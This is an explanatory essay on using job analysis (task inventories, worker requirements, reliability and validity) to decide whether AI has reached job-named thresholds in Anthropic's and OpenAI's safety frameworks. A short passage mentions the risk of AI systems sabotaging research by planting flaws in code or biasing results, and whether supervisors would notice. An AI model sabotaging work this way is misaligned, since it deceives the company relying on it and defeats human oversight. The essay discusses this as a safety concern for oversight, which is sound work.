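# Using job analysis to judge whether AI has automated a research job

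## Thresholds named after jobs, and what job analysis offers

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that promise stronger safeguards once their systems reach certain levels of capability. Some of these levels are named after human jobs, such as entry-level researcher, mid-career research engineer and research intern. A role-defined threshold is a capability level that a company states as the ability to do, replace or match a named human job. A threshold call is the decision about whether a given AI system has reached that level. The job title gives little guidance for making this decision. A research engineer writes code, but also picks which bug to chase first, notices when a result looks too good, and talks a colleague out of a bad experiment. If an AI system writes excellent code but never questions a suspicious result, the phrase "mid-career research engineer" is not enough to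 determine whether the system has reached the threshold.

Companies chose research jobs as markers because AI that does AI research could speed up its own development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find further improvements. A company with enough computing power could run many automated researchers in parallel and around the clock. Dangerous capabilities might then arrive before the defences against them, and experiments and code might pile up faster than human staff could check them. Shortages of computing power, or difficulty fitting AI into existing work, could slow the loop. Even so, a company that is late to recognise that AI has automated these jobs runs the loop with safeguards meant for weaker systems. Deciding too early means paying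 for safeguards it does not yet need.

Personnel psychologists, who study how workers are hired, trained and assessed, have long dealt with a similar problem. An employer must know what a job involves before judging whether an applicant can do it. Job analysis is the systematic study of what a job consists of and what it demands of the worker. It produces a description of the work and a list of worker requirements, which psychologists sort into knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics (KSAOs). For a research engineer, the knowledge might include how neural networks learn, and the skills might include debugging code that runs on hundreds of machines. Abilities, such as reasoning with numbers, are more general and more stable. "Other characteristics" covers the rest, including personality traits such as persistence.

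### Where the method comes from

Job analysis grew out of early twentieth-century efforts to study factory work and choose workers for it. In 1922 the psychologist Morris Viteles used it to select employees for a trolley-car company. The US government then used it on a much larger scale to produce the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a catalogue of the country's occupations.

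The two products of job analysis have separate origins in that project. Cain, in *Procedures Used to Produce the Fourth Edition Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, traces the department's methods to research programmes that began in 1934 and 1949. During the Depression, many qualified people were out of work, and officials could match them to vacancies by comparing their past work with what an employer wanted done, so a description of the work was enough. During the Second World War and the recovery after it, many applicants had little or no recent experience, so officials had to judge their potential. The 1949 programme therefore developed scales for rating the traits a job required. A newly trained AI model is in much the same position as those post-war applicants, because it has no work history and someone has to infer from other evidence what it could do.

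Cain reproduces a specimen of the form that the department's analysts filled in, for an information desk clerk in a department store's credit office. It divides the work into seven tasks and gives the share of working time for each:

| Task | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Answering inquiries and directing customers | 50% |
| Authorising the cashing of cheques | 5% |
| Processing changes of address | 10% |
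| Dealing with lost or stolen charge cards | 10% |
| Returning cards that customers left in the store | 5% |
| Sorting and recording credit applications | 10% |
| Ordering and storing supplies | 10% |

For worker requirements, the form lists three to five weeks of on-the-job training and a medium level of intelligence, verbal aptitude and numerical aptitude.

To fill in such a form, an analyst usually watched and interviewed one or two people in the job, then checked the results with their supervisor. The task descriptions were more reliable than the ratings analysts also had to give each job on 43 worker traits. For aptitudes, temperaments and interests, analysts could tell Cain only that they based their ratings on experience and a feel for the job. Observation worked badly where people did a wide variety of tasks over long periods, as researchers generally do. For such jobs, the department's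 handbook offered little beyond existing job descriptions, material from professional associations, and interviews away from the workplace.

Employers now use job analysis for much more than hiring. *Job Analysis*, from the US General Services Administration (GSA), lists training needs, grade levels, promotions, performance appraisals and the legal defence of hiring tests among its uses. The method has stayed in use partly because of the law. According to DCPAS's *Job Analysis Guide* (2021), written for the US Defense Department, federal regulations require agencies to base their employment practices on a job analysis that identifies the duties, the knowledge, skills and abilities needed to perform them, and the factors that matter in evaluating candidates. The Justice Department has since concluded that the Uniform Guidelines, a 1978 set of standards for hiring tests, were unlawful. The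 government's personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed references to them from its rules but kept the requirement for sound job analysis.

In all these uses, the analysis comes before the test. At a workshop on hiring forensic examiners, the psychologist Nancy Tippins said that psychologists need to understand a job's requirements before they develop a test for it (proceedings published by the National Academies as *Personnel Selection in the Pattern Evidence Domain of Forensic Science*, 2017). AI evaluation has often started with the test instead. Researchers have built many benchmarks (standard sets of problems for AI systems), which makes it easy to pick the hardest and treat a high score as evidence about the job. Chan and colleagues found that existing benchmarks dealt mainly with software engineering and neglected other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding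 which to pursue. Judging how much of the job these benchmarks miss requires a description of the job.

### Task, position, job and occupation

Everyday speech uses these four words loosely. The Labor Department's 1972 handbook, which Cain quotes, gives definitions of the first three that still serve.

A *task* is a distinct step in doing the work. Watching a large training run for signs of failure is a task. Reading the graph of the model's error is a smaller piece of that task, which the handbook calls an element.

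A *position* is all the tasks that one worker does, so a team of six people has six positions. One engineer's position might combine watching training runs, cleaning data and reviewing two colleagues' code.

A *job* is a group of positions that have the same major tasks and are similar enough for one analysis to cover them all. If four of the six engineers mainly build and watch training runs, those four hold the same job, even if their titles differ.

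An *occupation* is a group of similar jobs across many employers. For example, the occupation "computer and information research scientist" includes people at universities, AI companies and government laboratories.

The boundaries are less firm in practice than in the definitions. Cain found that analysts generally accepted the employer's view of which positions made up a job. The analysts also reported that one job in a small company was often several jobs in a large one. So research engineers at a ten-person start-up and at a company of several thousand may have little in common besides their title.

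A role-defined threshold names a job, but most evidence about AI concerns tasks, and the choice of unit can greatly change the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reviewed a well-known example. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated, extrapolated to the rest, and put about half of US employment at high risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues combined the same occupation scores with a survey of individual workers' tasks, and put 9 percent of employment at high risk across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The two figures cover different populations, and both are far too old to use as forecasts. But other task-based studies also found much smaller shares than Frey and Osborne did.

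Most task-level studies draw on the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, the database that the US Department of Labor uses in place of its old dictionary, which was last updated in 1991. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) report in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* that it covers more than 900 occupations and has about 20,000 task statements. It also rates each occupation's worker requirements, including 52 abilities, and its staff collect new data continuously. Putka and colleagues reviewed 19 main studies of AI's impact on work, 16 of which used O\*NET in some way. O\*NET is the natural place to start looking for a description of a research job, though its task statements have limits when the job is AI research.

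The studies used a database that job analysts built, but Putka and colleagues found that they took very little from the literature on how to analyse jobs or on what job performance is. Most rated tasks one at a time and added up the ratings. This misses how tasks depend on one another. For example, an engineer who designed an experiment reads its results differently from one who had no part in it. It also misses contextual performance, the psychologists' term for behaviour that keeps an organisation working but isn't anyone's listed task, such as helping a new colleague or volunteering for extra work. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect this behaviour far less than it affects tasks. If they are right, task-based studies have overstated how much of a job AI can do. They offer no measurements to support this prediction, but it gives an assessor a reason to look at the whole job as well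 as the list of tasks.

### Reliability and validity

Measurements of jobs and job candidates can be judged separately on reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. Texas Wesleyan University's textbook glossary, *Terms to Remember*, also includes agreement between different versions of the same test. Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a measurement. Textbooks often shorten this to whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, as eCampusOntario's *Key Terms* does. The longer definition is safer because the same test can support one conclusion but not another. It also matches the professional standard. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), the guidelines of the main American society of work psychologists, follow a wider set of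 testing standards that treat validity as a matter of how people interpret and use scores.

An invented example shows how a measure can be reliable but invalid. Suppose a company wants to know which of two AI systems is better at running experiments, and gives each the same 50-question quiz on machine learning three times. System A scores 46, 45 and 46, and System B scores 38, 39 and 38. Two graders mark every answer separately and almost never disagree. The quiz is reliable by ordinary standards, and it puts A well ahead. The company then gives each system 20 real experiments to carry out from start to finish. A gets usable results from 4 of them and B from 15. The quiz may measure textbook knowledge well, but it is not a valid measure of the ability to run experiments, and repeating it would not correct the ranking.

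Reliability still matters, because a score that varies widely between runs cannot support a firm conclusion. It is also much easier to demonstrate than validity, because a company can check it by rerunning the test, while validity requires evidence from outside the test, in this case the 20 experiments.

### A candidate that is not a person

The same quiz might have worked tolerably well for human applicants. Most people who can answer 46 hard questions about machine learning learned the answers over years in which they also ran experiments, broke things and asked for help, so a good score tends to come with skills the quiz doesn't measure. Personnel psychologists built their methods to compare people who share a common human background. An AI lacks that background, so its score may not indicate the same skills.

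This assumption is built into the instruments. The 1972 handbook's aptitude scale has five levels, each defined as a share of the population: level 1 is the top 10 percent, level 3 the middle third, and level 5 the lowest 10 percent. The clerk's "medium" intelligence therefore means medium among people, and the scale has no obvious place for a system that recalls facts better than nearly everyone but loses track of what it was asked to do an hour ago. The handbook's analysts could not give any job the lowest rating for intelligence, because the handbook assumed that every job needed at least the level above. The clerk's form also did not have to mention remembering at noon what a customer had said at eleven, because any adult who applied could do that. When the candidate is a machine, an analyst has to write down such abilities and test for them, and nobody has a complete list of them.

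Motivation raises a similar difficulty. Putka and colleagues describe a standard model in which job performance depends directly on knowledge of facts, practised skill, and motivation, meaning the choice to put effort into the work and keep it up. Employers test for knowledge and skill, but rely largely on pay, supervision and professional pride to motivate people. These do not carry over straightforwardly to AI systems, so evidence that a system can do a task does not show that it will do the task reliably when asked.

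Job analysis can still help an assessor judge whether AI has reached a threshold. The half that describes the work carries over with little change, because the description does not depend on who or what does the job. Most of the problems are in the worker requirements and in the inference from a test score to job performance, and the assessor has to rebuild both with evidence about machines.

The first step is to settle which job a threshold names and what would count as automating it. The next steps are to list the job's tasks, identify the judgement that the list leaves out, and rate how much of each task AI already does. The AI is then tested on samples of the work, and the results are checked to see whether they carry over to the job. The last steps are to find a way to combine the results while the job itself changes, and to set the standard by which the company decides whether AI has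 automated the job.

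## Deciding which job is meant and what counts as automating it

When companies define a threshold by a job role, they do so in a sentence or less, and most of the words can be read in more than one way. The reading an assessor chooses can decide whether the threshold has been met before anyone runs a test. The assessor therefore has to start from the exact wording, which differs between companies and has changed several times since 2024.

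### The thresholds as the companies wrote them

The last edition of Anthropic's safety framework to name a junior job was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two levels of AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI also named a research goal after a job, and defined that job in *Research acceleration* (2026), when it announced that it had met the goal.

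| Threshold or goal | Wording | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | In the policy from October 2024, a separate level from March 2025, dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI, High | As much impact as if every OpenAI researcher had "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | April 2025, framework still in use in August 2026 |
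| OpenAI, Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | As above |
| OpenAI, research intern | A system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days | Goal announced October 2025, declared met 6 September 2026 |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or a doubled rate of AI progress | April 2026, latest wording July 2026 |

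Reaching a safety threshold triggers new requirements. At the entry-level threshold, Anthropic would have had to protect its models against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and at Critical a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The research intern is only a goal, and reaching it triggers no requirements.

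OpenAI's High threshold refers to a job but is defined by AI's impact, not by whether AI can do that job. A system that writes good code in minutes but could never do an engineer's job might still speed researchers up as much as a human assistant would. The comparison is also hypothetical, because an assessor would have to estimate how much more OpenAI's researchers would have achieved in 2024 if each had had a human assistant.

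People at OpenAI have applied two different standards to the "research intern", and a system could meet either one and fail the other. In October 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. The definition that OpenAI later published with its announcement is more specific. It describes a kind of task, without comparing the system to a human intern, and it doesn't include choosing what to work on. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. But when The Information asked about progress towards the goal, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a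 human research intern for most tasks.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar threshold, but for a team instead of a single job. AI would meet it if it could fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

### From a job to a rate of progress

In 2026 Anthropic stopped using the job of an entry-level researcher to define its threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the job with a measure of speed. A model would now reach the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a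 single year". Anthropic explained that it could not yet specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, and that it preferred to ask developers for a strong argument that their systems were safe.

Readers pointed out that the new wording was also ambiguous, since it could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI makes every researcher at a company twice as productive, but the company has no additional computing power to run the extra experiments, so its models improve only 20 percent faster. The company has crossed the threshold if it refers to productivity, but is far from it if it refers to AI progress. In April, Anthropic said that it meant AI progress.

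The same revision, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, again included a test based on jobs, but on a much larger scale. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defined as within a factor of five.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) dealt with a further problem, which arises when AI prevents a slowdown instead of speeding up progress. Anthropic measures progress as a multiplication, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, a doubled rate would be about 81-fold. Now suppose chips become scarce and progress without AI's help would fall to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Since three squared is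 nine, AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise, even though models are improving no faster than before.

Anthropic decided that this case should not count, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. The current text therefore requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend leads to still greater acceleration. Anthropic concedes in its notes on the change that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

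If the concern is a feedback loop in AI research, the rate of progress is a more direct measure than job automation, and it reflects every bottleneck. If AI can do all the work of a junior researcher but computing power is the real constraint, progress will not double, and a threshold based on the rate will correctly not be met. A rate threshold also covers cases that a job threshold misses, such as AI that replaces nobody but makes every senior researcher far more effective.

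The disadvantage is that a rate describes a company or a whole industry over months or years, so nobody can test a newly trained model for it. An assessor has to wait for the acceleration or forecast it, and then separate AI's contribution from that of new staff and new chips. A job threshold applies to a particular system, so a company can gather evidence about that system before using it.

Job thresholds also cover a danger that has little to do with speed. Anthropic said in 2025 that its main concern at the entry-level threshold was sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, rather than theft of the models. A system that does a junior researcher's work has the same opportunities to plant a flaw in code or bias a result, whether or not it speeds up research. The 2026 policies cover this danger through a separate threshold, based on how much a company relies on its AI systems, what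 they have access to and how independently they can act. None of these conditions refers to a job, but an assessor would need to know what work the systems do to apply them.

OpenAI's framework still refers to the job, and so does Anthropic's clause about replacing its whole research staff, though that clause would apply much later than the old threshold. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding. The entry-level sentence is still the best one to practise on, because it is short and describes a recognisable person.

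### The entry-level sentence, phrase by phrase

"Researcher at Anthropic" could refer to more than one job. One junior researcher may train models while another studies what happens inside them, and a job analyst would count these as two jobs if their major tasks differ. The assessor can choose one named team, the most common junior position, or every junior position in the company. The last option is the strictest, since a single specialised team could delay the conclusion that the job has been automated for years.

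The phrase also doesn't specify a date, and the job is changing. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and a workday is eight hours of running time). A junior researcher who joins such a company spends part of the day directing agents, which few did in 2024. If the threshold refers to the job as it is now, it changes every time AI takes over another task, and a system that does everything a junior did in 2024 might still not meet it. If it refers to the job as it was in 2024, it stays fixed but gradually comes to describe work that no one is hired for. A fixed date is better for a safety threshold, because the danger depends on how much research AI can do, and that doesn't shrink when people move on to other tasks. OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline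 for its High threshold.

"Entry-level" suggests a standard of performance without specifying it. Suppose a company hired 20 junior researchers over two years and kept them all, and supervisors rank an AI system's work above that of seven of them. The system is better than the weakest acceptable hire but worse than the average one, and far from the best. The weakest acceptable hire is the natural standard for whether someone can do the job, because the company kept that person on. It is also the cautious choice, because a company can run thousands of copies of a system that only just meets it.

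The assessor also has to say which month of a junior's employment the comparison uses and whether the AI system has to improve over time. A junior mostly asks where things are in the first week but may be running experiments alone by the twelfth month, and companies hire juniors partly for what they will become. An AI system might start well ahead of a new junior and learn nothing from one month to the next.

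**"Remote-only"** excludes tasks that need a body, such as replacing a faulty machine, but still includes video calls and long message threads with colleagues. Someone must decide whether the system has to speak in meetings or may send written comments instead. A remote employee also receives accounts, passwords and permission to start experiments. If the company withholds these from the AI, it may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The threshold concerns ability, so a fair test would give the system equivalent access in a secured copy of the company's network. Even then, one test would not establish the upper limit of what the system can do. OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a model's full capabilities as a lower bound, because the software built around models keeps improving.

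"Fully automate" can mean at least three things, some more demanding than others. The system might have to do every task in the job, complete every project, or hold the whole position for months. Suppose it succeeds at 95 percent of tasks, and a typical project contains 20 of them. If any failed task makes the project fail and failures are independent, the system completes about 36 percent of its projects (0.95 to the power of 20). If it has six projects over six months, its chance of completing all of them is about 0.2 percent. In real projects, a failed task is often recoverable, because a competent worker notices and repairs most mistakes. The task-level score doesn't measure this ability to recover, so a 95 percent success rate on tasks is little evidence of whether the system could hold the position.

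Taken literally, "fully" is a standard that people don't meet either. Junior researchers abandon projects and get things wrong, so the standard should be their actual completion rate. One trivial exception, such as a form that only an employee may sign, should not delay the safeguards.

Beyond these phrases, the sentence leaves three conditions unstated.

One question is how much supervision the AI may have. A human junior has a manager who sets the work, answers questions and reviews the code, so a reasonable standard is to allow the AI the same amount of supervision. Allowing none would hold the AI to a stricter standard than the human, while allowing any amount would let a system that needs constant help count as fully automating the job. To apply this standard, the company has to measure how much supervision its juniors receive, and it should include the time supervisors spend finding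 mistakes as well as correcting them.

Another is cost and speed. A system that does a junior's work for a hundred times the salary, or takes a year to do a week's task, would hardly accelerate anything. Anthropic's factor of five was written for its whole research staff, but it would work here too. Ordinary use already costs as much as people do. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million.

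Finally, the company may reorganize its work around the AI. It could write more detailed assignments, divide projects into pieces that software can check, or move all the meetings to a senior colleague. Some of this is reasonable, since companies also adapt to new staff. It also happens without a plan. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where colleagues help them fix their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. But if a senior researcher now spends each morning breaking problems into pieces the AI can handle, part of the junior's job has moved to someone else, and the assessor should count that time as supervision.

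### One system, several answers

A system could plausibly do research tasks that take a skilled person three days, while needing two human corrections on each. OpenAI found at least one human intervention in over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The system meets OpenAI's definition of a research intern, which allows human direction and covers tasks that take a few days. It fails Anthropic's entry-level threshold if "fully" means without human help. If the threshold allows as much supervision as a human junior gets, the result depends on how much time supervising each one takes. A junior who completes 80 three-day tasks in a 240-day working year, and whose supervisor spends two hours a week on them for 48 weeks, gets 96 hours of supervision, or 72 minutes a task. If each correction to the AI's work takes 30 minutes, the system needs 60 minutes of supervision a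 task, which is less than the junior gets, so it passes.

Supervision takes those 60 minutes only if the supervisor already knows where the mistakes are. If finding them takes three hours of reading, supervision rises to four hours a task and the system fails. If "fully" means holding the position for six months, these figures don't settle the question, because someone else chose and ordered the tasks.

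The purpose of the threshold helps choose between these readings. If the worry is runaway speed, the assessor should ask how much the need for human time limits the number of copies a company can run. At one hour a task, 100 copies each doing 80 tasks a year would need 8,000 hours of supervision, or about four full-time supervisors for the work of 100 juniors. The corrections would hardly slow the company down, so it would be reckless to treat them as proof that the threshold is far away. At four hours a task, the company would need about 17 supervisors, which would slow it more but still not much. If the worry is sabotage, the number of hours matters less than whether anyone reads the work closely enough to notice a planted flaw. A supervisor who makes two quick corrections and approves the rest has not read it that closely.

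### A specification

The following paragraph settles each open point for an imaginary company. The choices are debatable, but two assessors who used it would at least be asking the same question.

> An AI system meets this threshold if it could hold the position of a researcher hired onto the model-training team with less than two years' experience. The attached task list describes the position as it stood on 1 January 2025. The benchmark is the weakest such hire the team kept, judged on the second half of their first year. For six months, the system must be able to take on the same mix of projects as that hire, decide what to do when a project stalls, and complete at least as large a share of projects to the team's usual standard. It gets the same accounts, tools and computing power for experiments as the hire, and may take part in meetings in writing. Staff may spend no more time per project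 directing, checking and correcting the system than they spent on the hire, and any work moved from this position to other staff counts towards that time. The system may cost up to five times as much as the hire but may not take longer over each project. The company may change the format of assignments but not the substance of the work. The comparison excludes tasks that law or company policy reserves for a human.

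The six months in this paragraph are part of the definition, not a test plan. A company that waited for a six-month trial to end would get its warning half a year late, possibly about a model it had already replaced. The first sentence is therefore worded "could hold", and the assessor has to predict the outcome from evidence that is quicker and cheaper to gather.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would conclude that a model had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Passing this simpler check would not show that it had, so Anthropic would then begin testing for the full threshold.

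### How exact a threshold should be

No company has published anything as detailed as the specification above. Critics have objected most strongly to OpenAI's Critical threshold, where the stakes are highest because the prescribed response is to stop development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the threshold's wording. OpenAI describes the first condition only as "a superhuman research-scientist agent" and gives no benchmark or method for recognising one. The second condition depends on a "generational" improvement, but OpenAI does not define a generation or explain how to tell that two improvements are equivalent. The threshold also refers to "several months", which could mean three or nine.

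The post also argues that the second condition comes too late. If "several months" means six, then six months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to 30 months of progress, which the post rounds up to about three years. This objection seems right about the second condition on its own, and OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator. OpenAI intends the High threshold to give earlier notice, and expects to have made significant progress by then on the safety work that Critical would require. How well this answers the objection depends on the wording of High, which relies on the hypothetical assistant.

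The claim that the second condition cannot be measured is harder to accept in full. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate of how fast training methods become more efficient, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. It suggests that this uncertainty might hide a fivefold acceleration, but the slow end of the interval is only about three times the fast end, so a fivefold change in that trend would probably show up. The post is more convincing when it adds that many recent gains come from later stages of training, for which the measurements are worse.

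To remedy this, the post proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50 percent time horizon has passed two months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, developed this measure, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The post chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper for a leading conference, and it acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. A company could not easily argue its way around such a rule. But the measure could still mislead, as in the earlier quiz example, where a consistent score ranked the wrong system first. Completing half of a set of two-month tasks is not the same as doing a researcher's job. A model might pass that mark while still unable to choose a worthwhile problem, or it might accelerate research greatly without reaching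 it.

The companies argue for leaving room for judgement because of this kind of mismatch. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, it argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It had earlier replaced the placeholder tasks in its first policy with what it considered better ones, then found that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. OpenAI likewise bases its decisions on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the test methods were, since a score from a faulty test should not be binding.

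These are good reasons to keep the tests flexible, but weaker reasons to leave the meaning of the threshold vague. A company can decide in advance that it means the weakest acceptable hire in a 2025 position, with ordinary supervision, and still change its tests every month as better ones appear. If it leaves those points open, it will settle them when a finished model is waiting and one answer would burden the company far more than the other. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, resolved unintended ambiguities. Both worked for the company that a stricter reading would burden.

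## Listing the tasks of a research job

The imaginary company's specification relies on an attached task inventory, which is a list of the tasks in a job, usually rated by time spent, importance or frequency. If the list leaves out a quarter of the job, an AI system could do every task on it and still be unable to do the job.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, sponsored a well-documented task inventory to help decide which clinic staff should do which work. Hysong, Best and Moore (2007) report in *Are we under-utilizing the talents of primary care personnel?* that 77 staff with six job titles, from doctors to clerks, produced a list of 243 tasks. Clinic work is very different from AI research, but the steps for listing the tasks are much the same.

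### Gathering the material

Documents are the easiest place to start. They include job descriptions, guides for new staff, project plans and records of past work. Anthropic, for example, has drawn a list of tasks from its own internal records. Job adverts are public and up to date, but Putka and colleagues warn that they follow no common quality standard and are arguably closer to marketing than to a description of the work. An advert for a research engineer is more likely to mention training large models than restarting them at night.

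Observation shows how people actually do the work. Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future of Health Care*, wanted to measure how much of the work in English general practices machines could do, so they first listed the tasks involved. A field researcher spent between three days and more than a week at each of six practices, watching staff, asking questions, and collecting manuals and photographs. The resulting list had over 130 tasks across 16 occupations. Staff often shared tasks and did them differently at different practices, which the researcher could not have learned from job titles.

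Observation works less well for research, so it is more useful to have job holders keep a diary, noting every hour or so what they are working on. Chan and colleagues suggest using time-tracking software to measure how AI researchers divide their time, and its records could serve the same purpose as a diary.

Interviews can reveal work that an analyst would miss by reading only published papers. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. One participant said that much of the job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would not mention.

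The choice of people to interview matters as much as the questions. Only two of Owen's eight participants distinguished between organising the computing resources for experiments and monitoring experiments under way. Those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as separate work, while those directly involved in large ones described it as a serious challenge. If a quarter of job holders would mention a task and the analyst picks people at random, the chance of missing the task is 0.75 to the power of the number of people interviewed. That is 56 percent with two people and 18 percent with six, and it takes eleven to bring it below 5 percent.

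Choosing the people to interview deliberately takes less work than doing more interviews. The VA project picked hospitals that differed in size, management and whether they taught medical students, because its advisers expected these differences to affect who did which tasks. *A Five-Component Validation Model For Functional Job Analysis* describes this as sampling situations instead of people. An AI company could choose teams that differ in the size of their experiments and in how much work they give to AI agents.

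The VA project got most of its material from panels of job holders. It held 15 two-day meetings, each for people with the same job title, at least a year's experience and a record of good performance. Supervisors did not attend, so that they would not influence what people said. The first panel for each job title wrote a task list from scratch, and panels at later hospitals corrected it and added missing tasks.

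### Writing a task statement

The panels used functional job analysis, a method that Sidney Fine developed from a project begun in 1948. Each task is written as one sentence that says who does what, to what, with which tools, on what instructions and for what result. *Benchmark Tasks for Job Analysis* (Fine and Getkate, 1995) keeps adjectives and adverbs out of the description and uses them only for performance standards. "Carefully reviews code" becomes "reviews code", and the standard of care goes in a separate entry. This separation is useful when the worker is an AI system, which may be able to do a task but not well enough.

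The GSA guide uses a shorter form with four questions: what the action is, to whom or what, why or to produce what, and with what tools. It leaves out the instructions, which matter a great deal in research. Functional job analysis rates instructions on an eight-level scale. At level 1 they prescribe nearly everything, as in routine factory work, and at level 8 the worker decides nearly everything, as a senior professor does in research. A task list could describe both "correct the error in line 40" and "find out why the new model is worse than the old one" as "debugs code", though an AI system that can do the first may be far from able to do the second.

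O\*NET statements often lack this detail. For the occupation closest to AI researcher, O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists* begins its task list with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." This has an action and a purpose, but it could describe anything from designing a chip to fixing a printer. One of the many tasks it covers could be written like this:

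| Element | Task statement |
|---|---|
| Worker | A research engineer on the model-training team |
| Action and object | compares the error graph and machine logs of a training run with those of earlier runs |
| Tools | using the monitoring dashboard, a log search tool and the training code |
| Instructions | following the team's checklist for machine faults, but choosing which other causes to investigate |
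| Purpose | in order to find out why the error rose and recommend whether to continue, restart or stop the run |

A separate performance standard might require the engineer to find the cause within two hours in nine cases out of ten. An assessor could turn this version into a test by giving an AI system the logs of a past failure whose cause is known. The assessor could not tell from the original statement what the test should contain.

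O\*NET's designers moved away from the detailed task lists of the old *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which described each job in its own terms. A Penn State World Campus course page, *Task-Oriented Job Analytic in More Detail*, lists the drawbacks of that approach: writing new tasks for every job was slow and expensive, the descriptions went out of date, and jobs were hard to compare. A company assessing one research job does not need to compare it with nursing or plumbing, but it still has to spend time and money on the detail, and the list will go out of date quickly.

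### Merging, checking and stopping

After the VA panels met, three trained analysts edited every statement until they agreed on the wording. They checked each statement against nine criteria, such as whether the action would logically produce the stated result. They also merged tasks that several panels had described in different words. If one AI team "debugs training code" and another "fixes errors in training scripts", the list probably needs only one entry. But "reviews a colleague's code" and "reviews an AI agent's code" may need two, because the reviewer may look for different mistakes. Cronshaw and colleagues warn that if analysts mistake small differences in wording for different tasks, every decision based on the list could be in doubt.

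The edited list then went back to the panel members, who said whether they did each task and rated from 0 to 100 how clearly it described their work. They also had to confirm that the list covered enough of their job. Hysong and colleagues put the minimum at 85 percent, while Cronshaw and colleagues, writing about the same project, put it at 95 percent.

For doctors, the average clarity rating was 86, and on average they did 95 percent of the tasks on their list. For health technicians, the average rating was only 52, and on average they did 58 percent of the tasks. The technicians' list covered about 60 percent of their work, partly because their panels had concentrated on clinical tasks. Even in this careful project, only 35 of the 77 panel members completed the review, and none of the 11 registered nurses did. An AI company should set aside paid time for the review, since busy researchers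 are probably no more likely than nurses to complete it otherwise.

The project then surveyed other staff about which tasks they did, including tasks that people with other job titles had listed. About a third replied (224 of 619). This step shows which tasks belong to one job and which are shared, so it would help separate a junior researcher's work from the whole team's.

An analyst can stop gathering material when new sources add no new tasks. Suppose the first panel lists 60 tasks, the second adds 14, the third adds 5 and the fourth adds none. This suggests the list is nearly complete if the fourth panel came from a different kind of team, but people who work alongside the third panel would probably name the same tasks anyway. Even with varied panels, the analyst should ask job holders how much of their time the list covers, because every panel may have left out the same dull work.

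### Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks

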